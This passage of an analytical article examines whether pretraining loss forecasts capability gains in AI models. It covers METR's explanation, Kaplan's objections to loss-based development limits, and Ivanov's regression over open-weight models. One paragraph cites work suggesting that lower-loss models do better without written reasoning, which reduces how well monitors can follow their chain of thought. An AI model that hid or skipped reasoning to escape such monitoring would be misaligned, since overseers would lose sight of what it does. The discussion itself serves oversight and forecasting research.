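OpenAI's loss barely moved in that period. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2's loss is close to that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. The index began rising faster while the loss was flat, and its pace didn't change when the loss later began falling faster.

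Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes. Models differ both in their loss and in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason at length, try several approaches or check an answer. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores even if the loss hardly changes. Both indices let a model use its tokens flexibly, so they reflect either kind of progress. According to METR, the balance between the two kinds of progress has varied across OpenAI's models over time.

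This easily accounts for GPT-4o and o3. Accounting for 2026 requires more of a coincidence, because gains from using tokens would have to slow down at about the time the loss began to fall faster, and by about the right amount to keep the index on its old line. METR presents this as a possible explanation, in a format that gets less review than its research reports.

This can be tested. If a lower loss mainly improves what a model can do without long reasoning, then scores on tests that forbid written reasoning should show a break in early 2026. The premise has some support. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with a lower base loss consistently do better without written reasoning.

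Another possibility is that the two scales don't have comparable units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, compares next-token prediction to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it. The index has a similar weakness, because the spacing of its points depends on modelling assumptions and on which benchmarks people chose to build. A sevenfold change on one scale could then correspond to a slight change on the other, and the lack of a matching break would need no explanation.

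A forecaster who converted loss directly into index points would have been badly wrong. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 nats and the index rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall of 0.117 nats on METR's fitted line between February and November 2026 would mean a rise of about 42 points, or two and a half years of progress in nine months. A rise that steep would have been obvious in both indices.

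### Where loss is useful and where it misleads

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. That fits the record of Marin and others, whose forecasts compared models with similar recipes on fixed text. A company that trains a new base model with roughly the same reinforcement learning as the last one can reasonably expect a lower loss to give a better product.

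Kaplan objects to a different use of loss. Pachocki had proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each limit until they understand and can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan sees three drawbacks to basing limits on loss. It misses gains from reinforcement learning, as with the three Claude Sonnet models. Developers can change the measured loss by altering the training set-up or the test format. And a limit on pretraining would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models more capable. Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial and wants to track several measures at once.

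The first two drawbacks apply to forecasts as well. Ivanov gives an extreme example of the second, a model that gives zero probability to the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could be as capable as any other model. No company would build such a model, but milder versions happen by accident, for instance when a model gives high probability to code in a different format from the test's.

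### Predicting particular abilities

The best evidence that loss does predict ability comes from the same analysis by Ivanov, which covers 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text written after the models' training data ended and corrected for differences between tokenizers. A linear formula fitted to predict the ECI from this loss and the release date explained 90 percent of the variation.

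The date stands in for everything that improves outside pretraining. At a fixed loss, the index rose 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of the trend (interval 35 to 75 percent) would have happened without any fall in loss. Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss, as Pachocki proposes, could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Even with a perfect forecast of loss, forecasters would still have to estimate about half of the growth in ability by other means.

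The formula explains 90 percent of the variation among the 19 models it was fitted to, but that doesn't show that it can predict new ones. Loss and date both moved steadily over the period, so with so few models it is hard to separate their effects. Ivanov also warns that the rate may not apply to the leading companies. OpenAI released o3 about four months after o1, with almost the same loss and an index score 6.5 points higher. Ivanov's rate gives a gain of two or three points over that interval.

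All of this concerns an average over many benchmarks. Individual abilities are harder to forecast, although Meta came close with Llama 3's reasoning score. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Bradley and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They found that each step in turning a model's probabilities into a test score weakens the relation between the score and scale.

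Predicting a model's score requires a forecast of how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change, which a scaling law for average loss doesn't provide. In a hypothetical example, a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and one of the wrong answers 0.35, so it gets the question wrong. A larger model gives the right answer 0.40 and the same wrong answer 0.42. Its loss on the right answer has fallen from 1.20 to 0.92 nats, but it still gets the question wrong. In another case, the probability of the right answer might hardly rise while that of the leading wrong answer collapses, and the score jumps.

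This problem is worse for long tasks. In the 100-step example, a tiny improvement in the reliability of each step turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, and nobody can infer that reliability from loss, which is an average over all text.

The OpenAI figures illustrate how little anyone knew in advance. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, responded in a remark quoted by Mowshowitz that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Abilities were matched to losses only after the models existed. Reinforcement learning had also improved in the meantime, so a model with the same loss trained with 2024 methods might not have produced the same results.

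Pachocki gave his expectation for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 in advance but didn't specify which abilities he expected, so almost any impressive result in that range would seem to confirm it. A testable forecast would name the tasks, the loss at which a model should complete them and the number of output tokens allowed, and its author would publish it before training ended, as Marin does with its loss forecasts.
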